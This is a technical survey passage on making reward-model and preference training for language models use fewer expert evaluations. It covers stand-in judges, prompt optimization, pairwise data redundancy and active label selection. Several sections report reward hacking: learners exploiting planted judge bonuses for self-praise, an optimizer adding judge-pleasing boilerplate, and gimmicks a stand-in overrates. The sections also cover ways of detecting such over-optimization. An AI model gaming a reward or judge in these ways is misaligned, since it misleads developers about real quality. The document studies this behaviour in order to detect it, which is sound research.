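These savings also depend on counting a score and a full critique as one sample each. That is fair when a language model writes both, but a person might take twice as long to write the critique. The 7,500 critiques would then take as long as 15,000 bare scores, which is still a tenth of the number direct training used. Human critiques might also be shorter or less consistent than Claude's. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and runs that differed only in random seed gave noticeably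 different results. The largest differences, such as 35% against 80%, are probably real, but the exact ratios could change a lot with a human expert.

### When agreement predicts improvement

It would save many evaluations if a developer could tell in advance whether a stand-in was good enough. Ye and Benton derive a simple rule for this. Suppose one step of training changes the probability of each output $y$ in proportion to the advantage $A_s$ that the stand-in gives it:

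$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_s(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up gives the change in the expert's average score:

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_s(x,y)\,A_e(x,y)\big]$$

where $A_e$ is the advantage according to the expert. If the two advantages are positively correlated, a small step against the stand-in should improve the real score.

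The rule applies only to the learner's current outputs, which training changes. For example, a learner's stories might be 49% poor, 49% good and 2% built around a gimmick that the stand-in overrates. The stand-in scores these 0, 1 and 2, while the expert scores them 0, 1 and −1. In this example, each unit of training multiplies the probability of a story by $e$ raised to the stand-in's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

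| Units of training | Share of gimmicks | Stand-in's average | Expert's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.12 | 0.49 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.41 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

The correlation starts high because gimmicks are so rare that a random sample of 100 stories has a 13% chance of containing none. Training then makes gimmicks common, and the expert's average peaks just as the correlation reaches zero. The rule is correct at every point, but the initial correlation of 0.69 does not indicate these later changes.

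In the real experiments, the rule failed even from one step to the next, mostly predicting improvement while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some faults, such as incoherent or very long outputs, can make the score collapse suddenly, whereas improvements come gradually. The rule also treats outputs as independent, although an update that encourages one story changes the probability of many others. They found agreement more useful for choosing between stand-ins built in similar ways than for deciding when to stop.

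### Catching over-optimization sooner

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when learners discover a stand-in's flaws by planting some. They added a bonus to a language-model judge's scores for answers with one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the learner began to exploit the bonus.

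This happened in six of eight combinations of task and flaw, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. On a health benchmark, training with an unaltered judge raised the learner's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Learners found a flaw sooner when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. Such a flaw barely lowers the correlation at the start, so for a developer who relies on measured agreement, the flaws that learners exploit earliest may also be the hardest to detect in advance.

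Because the onset varies so widely, a developer has to keep checking. Checking 100 samples every 50 steps takes 1,000 evaluations over 500 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three stronger language models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Individually, the models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. A developer could use such a panel for routine checks and save the expert for cases where the panel's scores stop rising, though the panel may miss some of the same problems as the stand-in.

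*EvalStop* (2026) automates the decision to stop training by monitoring scores on a separate evaluation. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimizing, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. It has not been tested on real training runs.

### Teaching the learner from the critique

A critique can also teach the learner directly, without a stand-in. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again. The aim is to improve the first attempt, since a user normally wants a good answer the first time, without a critique. In one method, a form of self-distillation, the model learns to produce its improved second attempt from the original task alone. In the other, *feedback modeling*, it learns to predict the critique as well as solve the task.

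Self-distillation needs a different baseline from ordinary GRPO. Suppose 25% of first attempts succeed, and the critiques make every second attempt succeed. Each second attempt then has an advantage of zero over the average second attempt. Song and colleagues use the average first attempt as the baseline instead, which gives each second attempt an advantage of +0.75.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the critiques:

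| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500, trained on DAPO problems) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, self-distillation worked much less well. The content of the critiques therefore helped, in addition to the chance to try again. But the critic was far larger than the learner, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the critic. The second attempts also need to be scored, so the gains at equal numbers of evaluations would be smaller than those in the table.

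### Rewriting the prompt instead of the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the feedback to rewrite its instructions. The best-known method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Run one of the current prompts on a few training tasks.
2. Show a language model the attempts, their scores and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or failed criteria, and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
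3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks.
4. If it does better, test it on a full validation set and add it to the pool.

GEPA chooses the next prompt to improve from among those that score best on at least one validation task. A search that always improves the prompt with the best overall score tends to get stuck, because it never develops prompts with ideas that are useful for only a few tasks.

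On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average, roughly six times fewer. The widely quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from an instruction-following test where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. On that test, GEPA gained only 1.7 points and GRPO ended slightly below the untrained model. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), 38% to 32%.

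GEPA used most of its attempts for validation, which only helps it choose between prompts. The number of attempts it learned from ranged from 79 to 737. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts the number of full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants performed better on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Validating too little has its own risk, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the apparent gain from picking the best of $k$ prompts that are in truth no better than the original:

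$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation tasks and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the spread, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores. In one run with 100 tasks and nine prompts, the formula gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and on new questions it scored 0.8 points below the original. Picking the best of 20 rubrics for a stand-in has the same problem.

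Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised two current models' accuracy on MATH-500, from 82.8% to 90.4% and from 85.2% to 90.8%, but helped neither on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. Agrawal and colleagues had reported gains of 20 points or more on HotpotQA, but their system had to search for the documents, so a better prompt could also improve the search. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the documents with each question.

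Overfitting can also be visible in the prompt itself. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. Most of the added text was lessons about particular training tasks, and the prompt made the agent worse on new tasks. A rewritten prompt can exploit a judge as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimizer that added a boilerplate opening full of terms the judge rewarded to every answer, which raised the score without improving the content.

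Ye and Benton tried GEPA on their two tasks with budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert labels. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for research plans, well below what the fine-tuned stand-ins recovered. An instruction can prompt a model to use an ability it already has, such as searching for a missing fact, but it probably can't improve the prose style of an eight-billion-parameter model.

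Prompt rewriting and weight training can work together. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, so that the prompts stored lessons about the task while the weights changed more slowly. The combination matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps on three tasks. Its projected final accuracy was also higher, for example 47.4% against 43.0% at predicting the output of programs. The prompt search between training steps also needs evaluated attempts, so the saving in evaluations should be smaller than the saving in steps.

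## Why many preference pairs can hold little evidence

People often find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to score either one or write a critique. Many developers therefore collect *preference pairs*, each with two outputs for the same task and a label for the better one. A developer can evaluate each pair separately, but can also derive dozens of pairs from a single ranking, so a dataset can contain far more pairs than separate evaluations.

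Even quick labels become expensive in large numbers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, put the cost of a pair at $0.10 to $0.70, with each judgement taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. In *Preference Data*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000. Judging two research plans would take much longer than five minutes.

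### From pairs to scores

The usual way to learn from pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one four points ahead wins 98% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

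A stand-in reward trained on pairs is usually a neural network that produces these scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses no stand-in and instead treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the score of output $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its starting version and $\beta$ is a constant. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels then trains the model directly.

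A preference label carries at most one bit, and it leaves out how much better the winner was. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. With about 30% fewer pairs, its reward model matched the final score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a standard benchmark. It is less clear whether the method needs fewer evaluations, since measuring agreement takes several judgements of the same pair. Recording how long annotators took to respond would have required no extra judgements, but response time was not a useful sign of strength.

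### One ranking of nine outputs

Suppose an evaluator ranks nine outputs from best to worst. The ranking implies a winner for each of the $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs. But nine outputs have only $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits. Similarly, only eight of the 36 differences between the outputs' scores are independent. Once the developer knows the difference between the first score and each of the other eight, subtraction gives the remaining 28.

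The pairs also share errors. Suppose the evaluator's impression of each output contains independent noise with variance $s^2$. The impressions $a$, $b$ and $c$ of three outputs give the differences $a - b$ and $a - c$, each with a noise variance of $2s^2$. Both contain the same error in $a$, so their covariance is $s^2$ and their correlation is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2 \times 2s^2}} = 0.5$$

If the evaluator overrates one output, it can win all eight of its pairs because of a single mistake.

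A developer could instead have someone judge each of the 36 pairs separately, with a fresh reading each time. There would still be only eight unknown differences, but each judgement would have its own errors, and together the judgements could carry up to 36 bits.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, provide a way to compare the two. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by having the evaluator choose the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $k$ equally good outputs, their proof implies that the information in a ranking is proportional to

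$$k - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

This is 0.5 for a single pair and 6.17 for a ranking of nine, so the ranking is worth about 12 separately judged pairs.

| Outputs ranked | Pairs implied | Maximum bits | Equivalent number of separately judged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

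Rankings can still be a good use of an expert's time. An expert has to read about 24 outputs to judge 12 separate pairs, but only nine to rank nine outputs. If reading takes most of the time, the ranking gives more than twice as much evidence per hour. But a person can keep only so many outputs in mind, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) cites a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once.

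### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. A standard formula for data that comes in equal groups is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of pairs, $m$ is the number in each group and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two pairs in the same group. With 1,000 prompts, 36 pairs per prompt and $\rho = 0.2$, this gives $36{,}000 / (1 + 35 \times 0.2) = 4{,}500$. The developer has 36,000 pairs but only as much evidence as 4,500 independent ones would provide.

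The 0.2 is an illustrative average. In a ranking of nine outputs, each pair shares an output with 14 of the other 35 pairs. If its correlation were 0.5 with each of those 14 and zero with the rest, the average would be 0.2.

For a careful ranking, 4,500 is probably too low. Some overlapping pairs, such as $a - b$ and $b - c$, have a correlation of −0.5, which partly cancels the positive correlations. The calculation based on Hajek and colleagues would give about 12,300. But an evaluator who misread the prompt or has unusual tastes can affect all 36 pairs at once, which raises $\rho$.

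As $m$ grows, the effective number of pairs per prompt approaches $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, pairs from one prompt can never be worth more than five independent pairs, so further evidence has to come from new prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about generating attempts. If every attempt costs the same, its theory strongly favours more prompts over more attempts per prompt. Several attempts per prompt make more sense when starting a new prompt is expensive. Likewise, several comparisons per prompt should make more sense when an expert has to read a long brief first.

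### What happened when OpenAI shuffled its pairs

OpenAI encountered this problem when it built InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. It learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

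In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight pairs. A single pass through the shuffled pairs could therefore update the model on the same output eight times, much like eight passes through a smaller dataset. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch, so they contributed to a single update. Accuracy on new comparisons improved a lot, and the reward model processed each output only once per pass.

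The fix let the model use its existing evidence properly but added no new evidence. The published formula also divides by the number of pairs in a ranking, which stops long rankings from dominating. But a ranking of nine outputs then counts as much as a ranking of four, although by the calculation above it holds about three times as much evidence. Hajek and colleagues divide by $k - 1$ instead, so each ranking's weight is proportional to its number of outputs.

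Later theory supports splitting rankings into pairs, provided the developer counts each ranking, rather than each pair, as one sample. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* proves an error bound for this method that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rankings. Fitting the complete ranking directly is more efficient with very large datasets, though *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that simple splitting performs about as well when rankings are complete.

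An evaluator might give only a partial ranking, for example by identifying the third-best output without ordering the ones above or below it. Khetan and Oh's *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) shows that treating pairs from such data as independent can give inconsistent estimates, which may converge to the wrong answer however much data the developer collects. They correct this by weighting the pairs unequally, based on how the evaluator's answers connect the outputs.

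More recent measurements also show that the number of pairs is a poor guide to their value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. Redundancy may not be the only reason, since uncurated pairs can also have wrong labels.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained the same simple reward model separately on four public datasets, using 10,000 preference pairs from each. They tested each trained model on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave the best result, as expected, but accuracy still varied by more than four points among the other three datasets.

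Pukdee and colleagues explain the differences by two properties. The *margin* is the size of the score differences the model has to learn, and *connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. Two safety datasets had large margins but low connectivity to UltraFeedback's general instructions, and they did worse than a dataset with smaller margins and much higher connectivity.

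### Five kinds of redundancy

Redundant pairs cause different problems depending on what they have in common:

| What the pairs have in common | Main problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical outputs | Wasted labels | Generate more outputs and compare ones that differ |
| Labels implied by other labels | False confidence | Count rankings, and keep each prompt's pairs together |
| A long shared opening | False confidence | Count distinct openings, and sample new ones |
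| Labels the model already predicts | Wasted labels | Label only a few, as a check |
| One irrelevant trait, such as length | Biased results | Balance the trait between winners and losers |

When two outputs are nearly identical, the preference label is close to random. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), if evaluators prefer one output with probability $0.5 + \delta$, it takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ independent judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they prefer it 53% of the time, that is about 2,900 judgements. Lee studied comparisons between whole models, many of which were close. On a platform for comparing AI-written code, 41% of the comparisons had a margin of ten percentage points or less.

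A preference label that is as unpredictable as a coin toss carries a full bit of information, but most of that bit reflects the evaluator's momentary choice, and very little of it is about quality. Such labels look informative if a developer considers only how hard they are to predict.

Similar outputs can also interfere with each other in DPO. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that training on one pair raised the probability of the winning response and of a response with a similar meaning. But when they trained on many pairs together, the probabilities of many winning responses fell. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses, because an update for one response can move the probability of a similar one in the wrong direction.

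Labels implied by other labels do the most harm when a developer tests the reward model. If the training set contains "A beats B" and "B beats C", and the test set contains "A beats C", the model can get the test pair right without having learned anything that applies to new prompts. Developers can prevent this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in either the training set or the test set. An implied label can also be wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences can be intransitive in complex cases, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C may still prefer C to A. Judging a few implied pairs directly would show how often this happens.

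A model learns little from a preference pair whose label it already predicts. Kim and colleagues prove that a DPO update changes a response's score in proportion to the gap between its true chance of winning and the model's estimate of that chance. If the true chance is 97% and the estimate is 95%, the gap is 0.02. If the true chance is 80% and the estimate is 50%, the gap is 0.30, so the average update is 15 times as large, other things being equal. Easy pairs can also make a test misleading, because a model can score well on them while failing on close calls.

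Large margins help because a model can learn large differences from a few labels, but once it has learned them, more labels of the same kind add little. Pukdee and colleagues found in a synthetic task that connectivity was low when the losing outputs were extremely bad and when they were almost as good as the best. A mixture of margins is therefore safer than either extreme. A developer can also select pairs by the model's uncertainty as training proceeds.

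An irrelevant trait is the most serious of the five problems because more data does not correct it. Suppose the longer answer wins in 8,000 of 10,000 independently judged pairs. A reward model can then get 80% of the labels right by counting words. Another 90,000 pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but the model would still reward length. The clearest evidence against rewarding length comes from the 2,000 pairs in which the shorter answer won. Lambert lists length, formatting and the excessive influence of an answer's first words among the known biases in preference data.

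A developer can reduce the problem by comparing answers of similar length, or by choosing pairs so that the longer answer wins about half the time. The developer can also edit one answer to produce the other, so that they differ only in the property of interest. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fail on such pairs, since it suits data in which the winning and losing answers are independent of each other once the prompt is fixed. Its scores may be unreliable even if every label is correct.

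### Segments and branches

Splitting long attempts into steps can produce more pairs without adding much evidence. Suppose two attempts have ten steps each and the evaluator prefers the first attempt. A developer could match the attempts step by step and give all ten pairs the same label. Since every label comes from the same judgement, the correlation between labels is $\rho = 1$ and the effective sample size is $10/(1 + 9) = 1$. Some of the labels are probably also wrong, because the losing attempt may have been better at some steps.

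Branching has a similar effect. Suppose a developer takes two openings, samples ten endings for each and has an evaluator score all 20 attempts. The scores yield 190 pairs, of which 100 compare one opening with the other. Those 100 pairs may give strong evidence about which of the two openings is better, but almost none about what makes an opening good in general.

The other 90 pairs compare endings that follow the same opening. They help with credit assignment because the opening can't explain why one attempt did better. But they still come from 20 evaluations, and they show only which endings work after those two openings. To learn about openings, the developer should use the next evaluation to test a new one.

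Conversations raise the same issue. Lambert describes how developers make each turn of a conversation into a separate training example that includes everything before it. A ten-turn conversation then supplies ten examples, all containing its first turn. Lambert cautions that developers have to do this carefully to avoid biasing the data.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

When labeling outputs costs much more than generating them, a developer can generate many and label only the most useful pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) works out which pairs are most useful for DPO. The developer chooses all the pairs before labeling starts, which suits companies that send out labeling work in large batches.

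They measure success by how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable one, counting both reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under their assumptions, and with enough labels, this shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

and no method can do better than a smaller constant times the average of the same quantity over plausible reward functions. Here $n$ is the number of labels. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how strongly the chosen pairs test each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and $I$ records how much each direction affects what the model writes. The dagger denotes an inverse, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries.

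Suppose a model can improve in accuracy and in tone, both matter equally, and each pair differs by one unit in only one of them. If 90% of the pairs differ in accuracy and 10% in tone, the trace is $1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1$. With an even split it is $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$, so the uneven set needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same bound. If every pair differs only in accuracy, collecting more labels on those pairs cannot achieve the bound.

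The ideal choice depends on the best model's parameters, which the developer doesn't know yet. Han and colleagues prove that using the starting model's parameters works nearly as well if they are close to the best model's. In their synthetic tests, this version did almost as well as the ideal one. Picking pairs from the outputs the starting model was most likely to write did badly, and in one test it hardly improved with more labels.

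They also compared their method with two earlier ones in a synthetic task with 200 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. Its shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than Dope's, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, which normally chooses pairs repeatedly during training. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these figures are also the percentages of labels saved.

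The evidence from language models is weaker. With GPT-2-large and 175 labels on film reviews, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than arbitrary pairs. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 80,400 or 96,480 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4.1 preferred the method's answers more often than those from a model trained on arbitrary pairs. Choosing pairs arbitrarily is an easy method to beat, and Han and colleagues did not test models anywhere near the size of current ones.

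*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends picking the best output from a large pool for each pair when labels are scarce, and using smaller pools and more pairs when labels are plentiful. But picking the best output also takes evaluations. A knockout tournament among eight outputs takes seven comparisons over three rounds. The advice makes sense for images, where a person can pick a favourite at a glance, but much less sense for research plans.

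### What pairs can't reveal in any number

Pairwise choices lack some information even when every label is independent. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies correlation between one person's tastes for different outputs. For example, someone who likes one blunt answer will probably like another. This differs from the correlation $\rho$ in the formula for effective sample size, which describes errors that labels share.

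Suppose A and B are blunt answers and C is a gentle one, and that across the whole population each answer beats each other answer half the time. This could be true if people's tastes for the three are unrelated. It could also be true if everyone likes A and B almost equally, with half the population preferring both to C. No number of pairwise choices can distinguish the two cases, but asking people to choose the best of three can:

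| Tastes in the population | Any two answers | Best of three: A | Best of three: B | Best of three: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A and B almost interchangeable | 50% each | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that when a population's tastes follow a multivariate normal distribution, infinitely many other populations would produce exactly the same pairwise results for any set of three or more outputs. They also prove that the probabilities of each best-of-three choice uniquely determine the averages and correlations of those tastes, apart from shifts and rescalings that don't affect anyone's choices. For $n$ outputs, their method uses on the order of $n^2$ trios, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number of possible trios grows as $n^3$.

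A complete ranking shows which of any three outputs the evaluator likes best, but splitting it into pairs and mixing them with other people's pairs loses that information. Developers should therefore keep rankings whole if they want to predict what a particular user will like, though the loss doesn't matter if they only want a single average score for everyone.

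## Choosing what to send to the evaluator

A developer can increase how much a model learns from each evaluation by asking for a critique or a ranking, and also by choosing which outputs to evaluate. The usual rule is to pick the outputs whose reward is most uncertain, but some kinds of uncertainty are not worth using an evaluation to reduce.

### Doubt about the reward and noise in the judge

Suppose a developer has a stand-in reward and can request one more human judgement. Query A compares two answers that say the same thing in different words, and query B compares a blunt answer with a tactful one. The labels so far fit equally well with the theory that people nearly always prefer the blunt answer and the theory that they nearly always prefer the tactful one.

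| Query | First answer wins, theory 1 | First answer wins, theory 2 | Average prediction | Expected information about which theory is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two paraphrases | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| B: blunt or tactful | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

The stand-in predicts 50% for both queries. One judgement on B moves its prediction for that pair to about 90% or 10%, but even a thousand judgements on A leave its prediction for A at 50%. The uncertainty about A comes from noise in the judge (*aleatoric* uncertainty), which more labels can't remove. It is worth using evaluations to reduce the uncertainty about B, because there the stand-in is unsure of the reward itself (*epistemic* uncertainty).

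A single reward model that outputs 50% can't distinguish the two cases. The standard remedy is to train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random parameters. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and differ where they don't. The developer then looks for pairs on which the models' predictions differ, rather than pairs whose average prediction is near 50%.

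*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that selection worked best when disagreement was measured by whether plausible models differ on the most likely label. If one model gives an answer a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 95%, they agree by this measure because both predict the same winner.

### The best of 120 pairs

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference labels as follows:

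1. The current model writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts, for each pair, the chance that one response would beat the other.
3. The pair with the highest variance across the 100 predictions goes to the judge.
4. After 64 prompts, the new labels update the reward model and its heads, and the reward model's scores then update the language model.

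The heads are small networks on top of one shared reward model, so all 100 add well under 5% to its parameters. Each head sums the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The random networks make the heads' scores differ at the start, and training should remove these differences only where the labels provide relevant evidence. Each update also trains the language model on 64 more prompts without labels, using only the reward model's scores.

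With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000, but selection accounts for only part of that tenfold reduction. The offline method collected every label on responses from the starting model, fitted a reward model once, and then trained against it. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that updated both models after every 64 labels but sent the judge a random two of the 16 responses. It did much better than offline training, and adding selection improved the results further. This second comparison isolates the effect of selection, except that the shape of the reward heads also changed, which did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues plot separate curves but give a multiple only for online training and selection combined.

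The online version also had to avoid a problem with earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then collapsed. Its update changes the probability of a response in proportion to its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to both values prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

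In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance across the heads was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a judge's choice between those would teach the model nothing about the task. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model had not yet seen any labels, so the heads could only have been responding to how different the responses were. Some of the early benefit may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a much simpler rule could also do. Later in training, the variance should also fall for pairs that differ but whose winner the reward model has learned to predict.

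The choices between these pairs came from a reward model, not from people. That model was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and it also scored the final results. It sampled each choice using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner's reward model also assumes. Human judges have moods, misread prompts and sometimes hold intransitive preferences, so the saving could be smaller with real people.

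The paper's more famous figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The 1,000-fold figure requires extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 in the experiment. It is also very sensitive to $b$. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.9, the saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold.

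### Pairs to ask about and pairs to train on

The most uncertain pair is not always the best one to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses from 30 open-weight models and used an ensemble to choose one pair per prompt for a large language model to judge. One rule picked the pair with the most uncertain winner. Another, DeltaUCB, picked the pair with the largest quality gap that was plausible under the ensemble.

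Suppose the ensemble can place each response's score only within a range:

| Pair | Range for first response | Range for second response | Chance that the first wins | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | 1.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 88% to 98% | 4.0 |
| Unclear winner | −0.5 to 2.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 8% to 97% | 3.5 |

The uncertainty rule picks the pair whose winner is unclear, while DeltaUCB picks the pair with a clear gap. In the experiments, DeltaUCB and a similar rule based on random draws from the ensemble beat the pure uncertainty rule. They also matched or beat earlier ways of building datasets while using as little as a sixth of the labels.

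This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, but the two projects used their pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the final model directly on the labeled pairs, so the pairs they chose for labeling were also their training data. Asghari and colleagues made the two choices separately. They sent the most uncertain pair to the judge, but also trained the language model on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because choosing for large gaps also produced better reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' tests.

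### Paying to see a reward

The idea of penalizing a learner for each reward it observes is older than preference training of language models. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, an agent decides at every step whether to observe its reward, which incurs a fixed query cost. The agent receives the reward either way, and it aims to maximize total reward minus total query costs.

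A reward is worth evaluating only if knowing it could change what the agent does. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the value of that position can't affect any choice. Krueger and colleagues illustrated this with an environment shaped like a long Y. The agent has to walk the whole stem before it reaches the fork, so it should request only the rewards in the two end states, however uncertain it is about the others.

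Knowing when to stop requesting evaluations is harder. Suppose option A has succeeded in six of ten trials (60%) and option B in five (50%). One more success would raise B only to 55%, and one more failure would lower A only to 55%, so no single observation can change the choice. An agent that values observations one at a time will therefore stop immediately, although ten more might show that B is better. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and requesting them only if their total cost is less than a set fraction of the expected loss from committing now.

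Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, asked the same question about a fixed set of recorded attempts, where the developer can label only some of the states with rewards. No simple rule for choosing the states worked best in every task. In a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, labeling half the states at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while labeling the states that appeared most often in the data gave 0.2. The most frequent states tended not to include the doorway or the states beyond it. On a grid beside a cliff, random labeling did far worse than labeling the states that the current policy visited.

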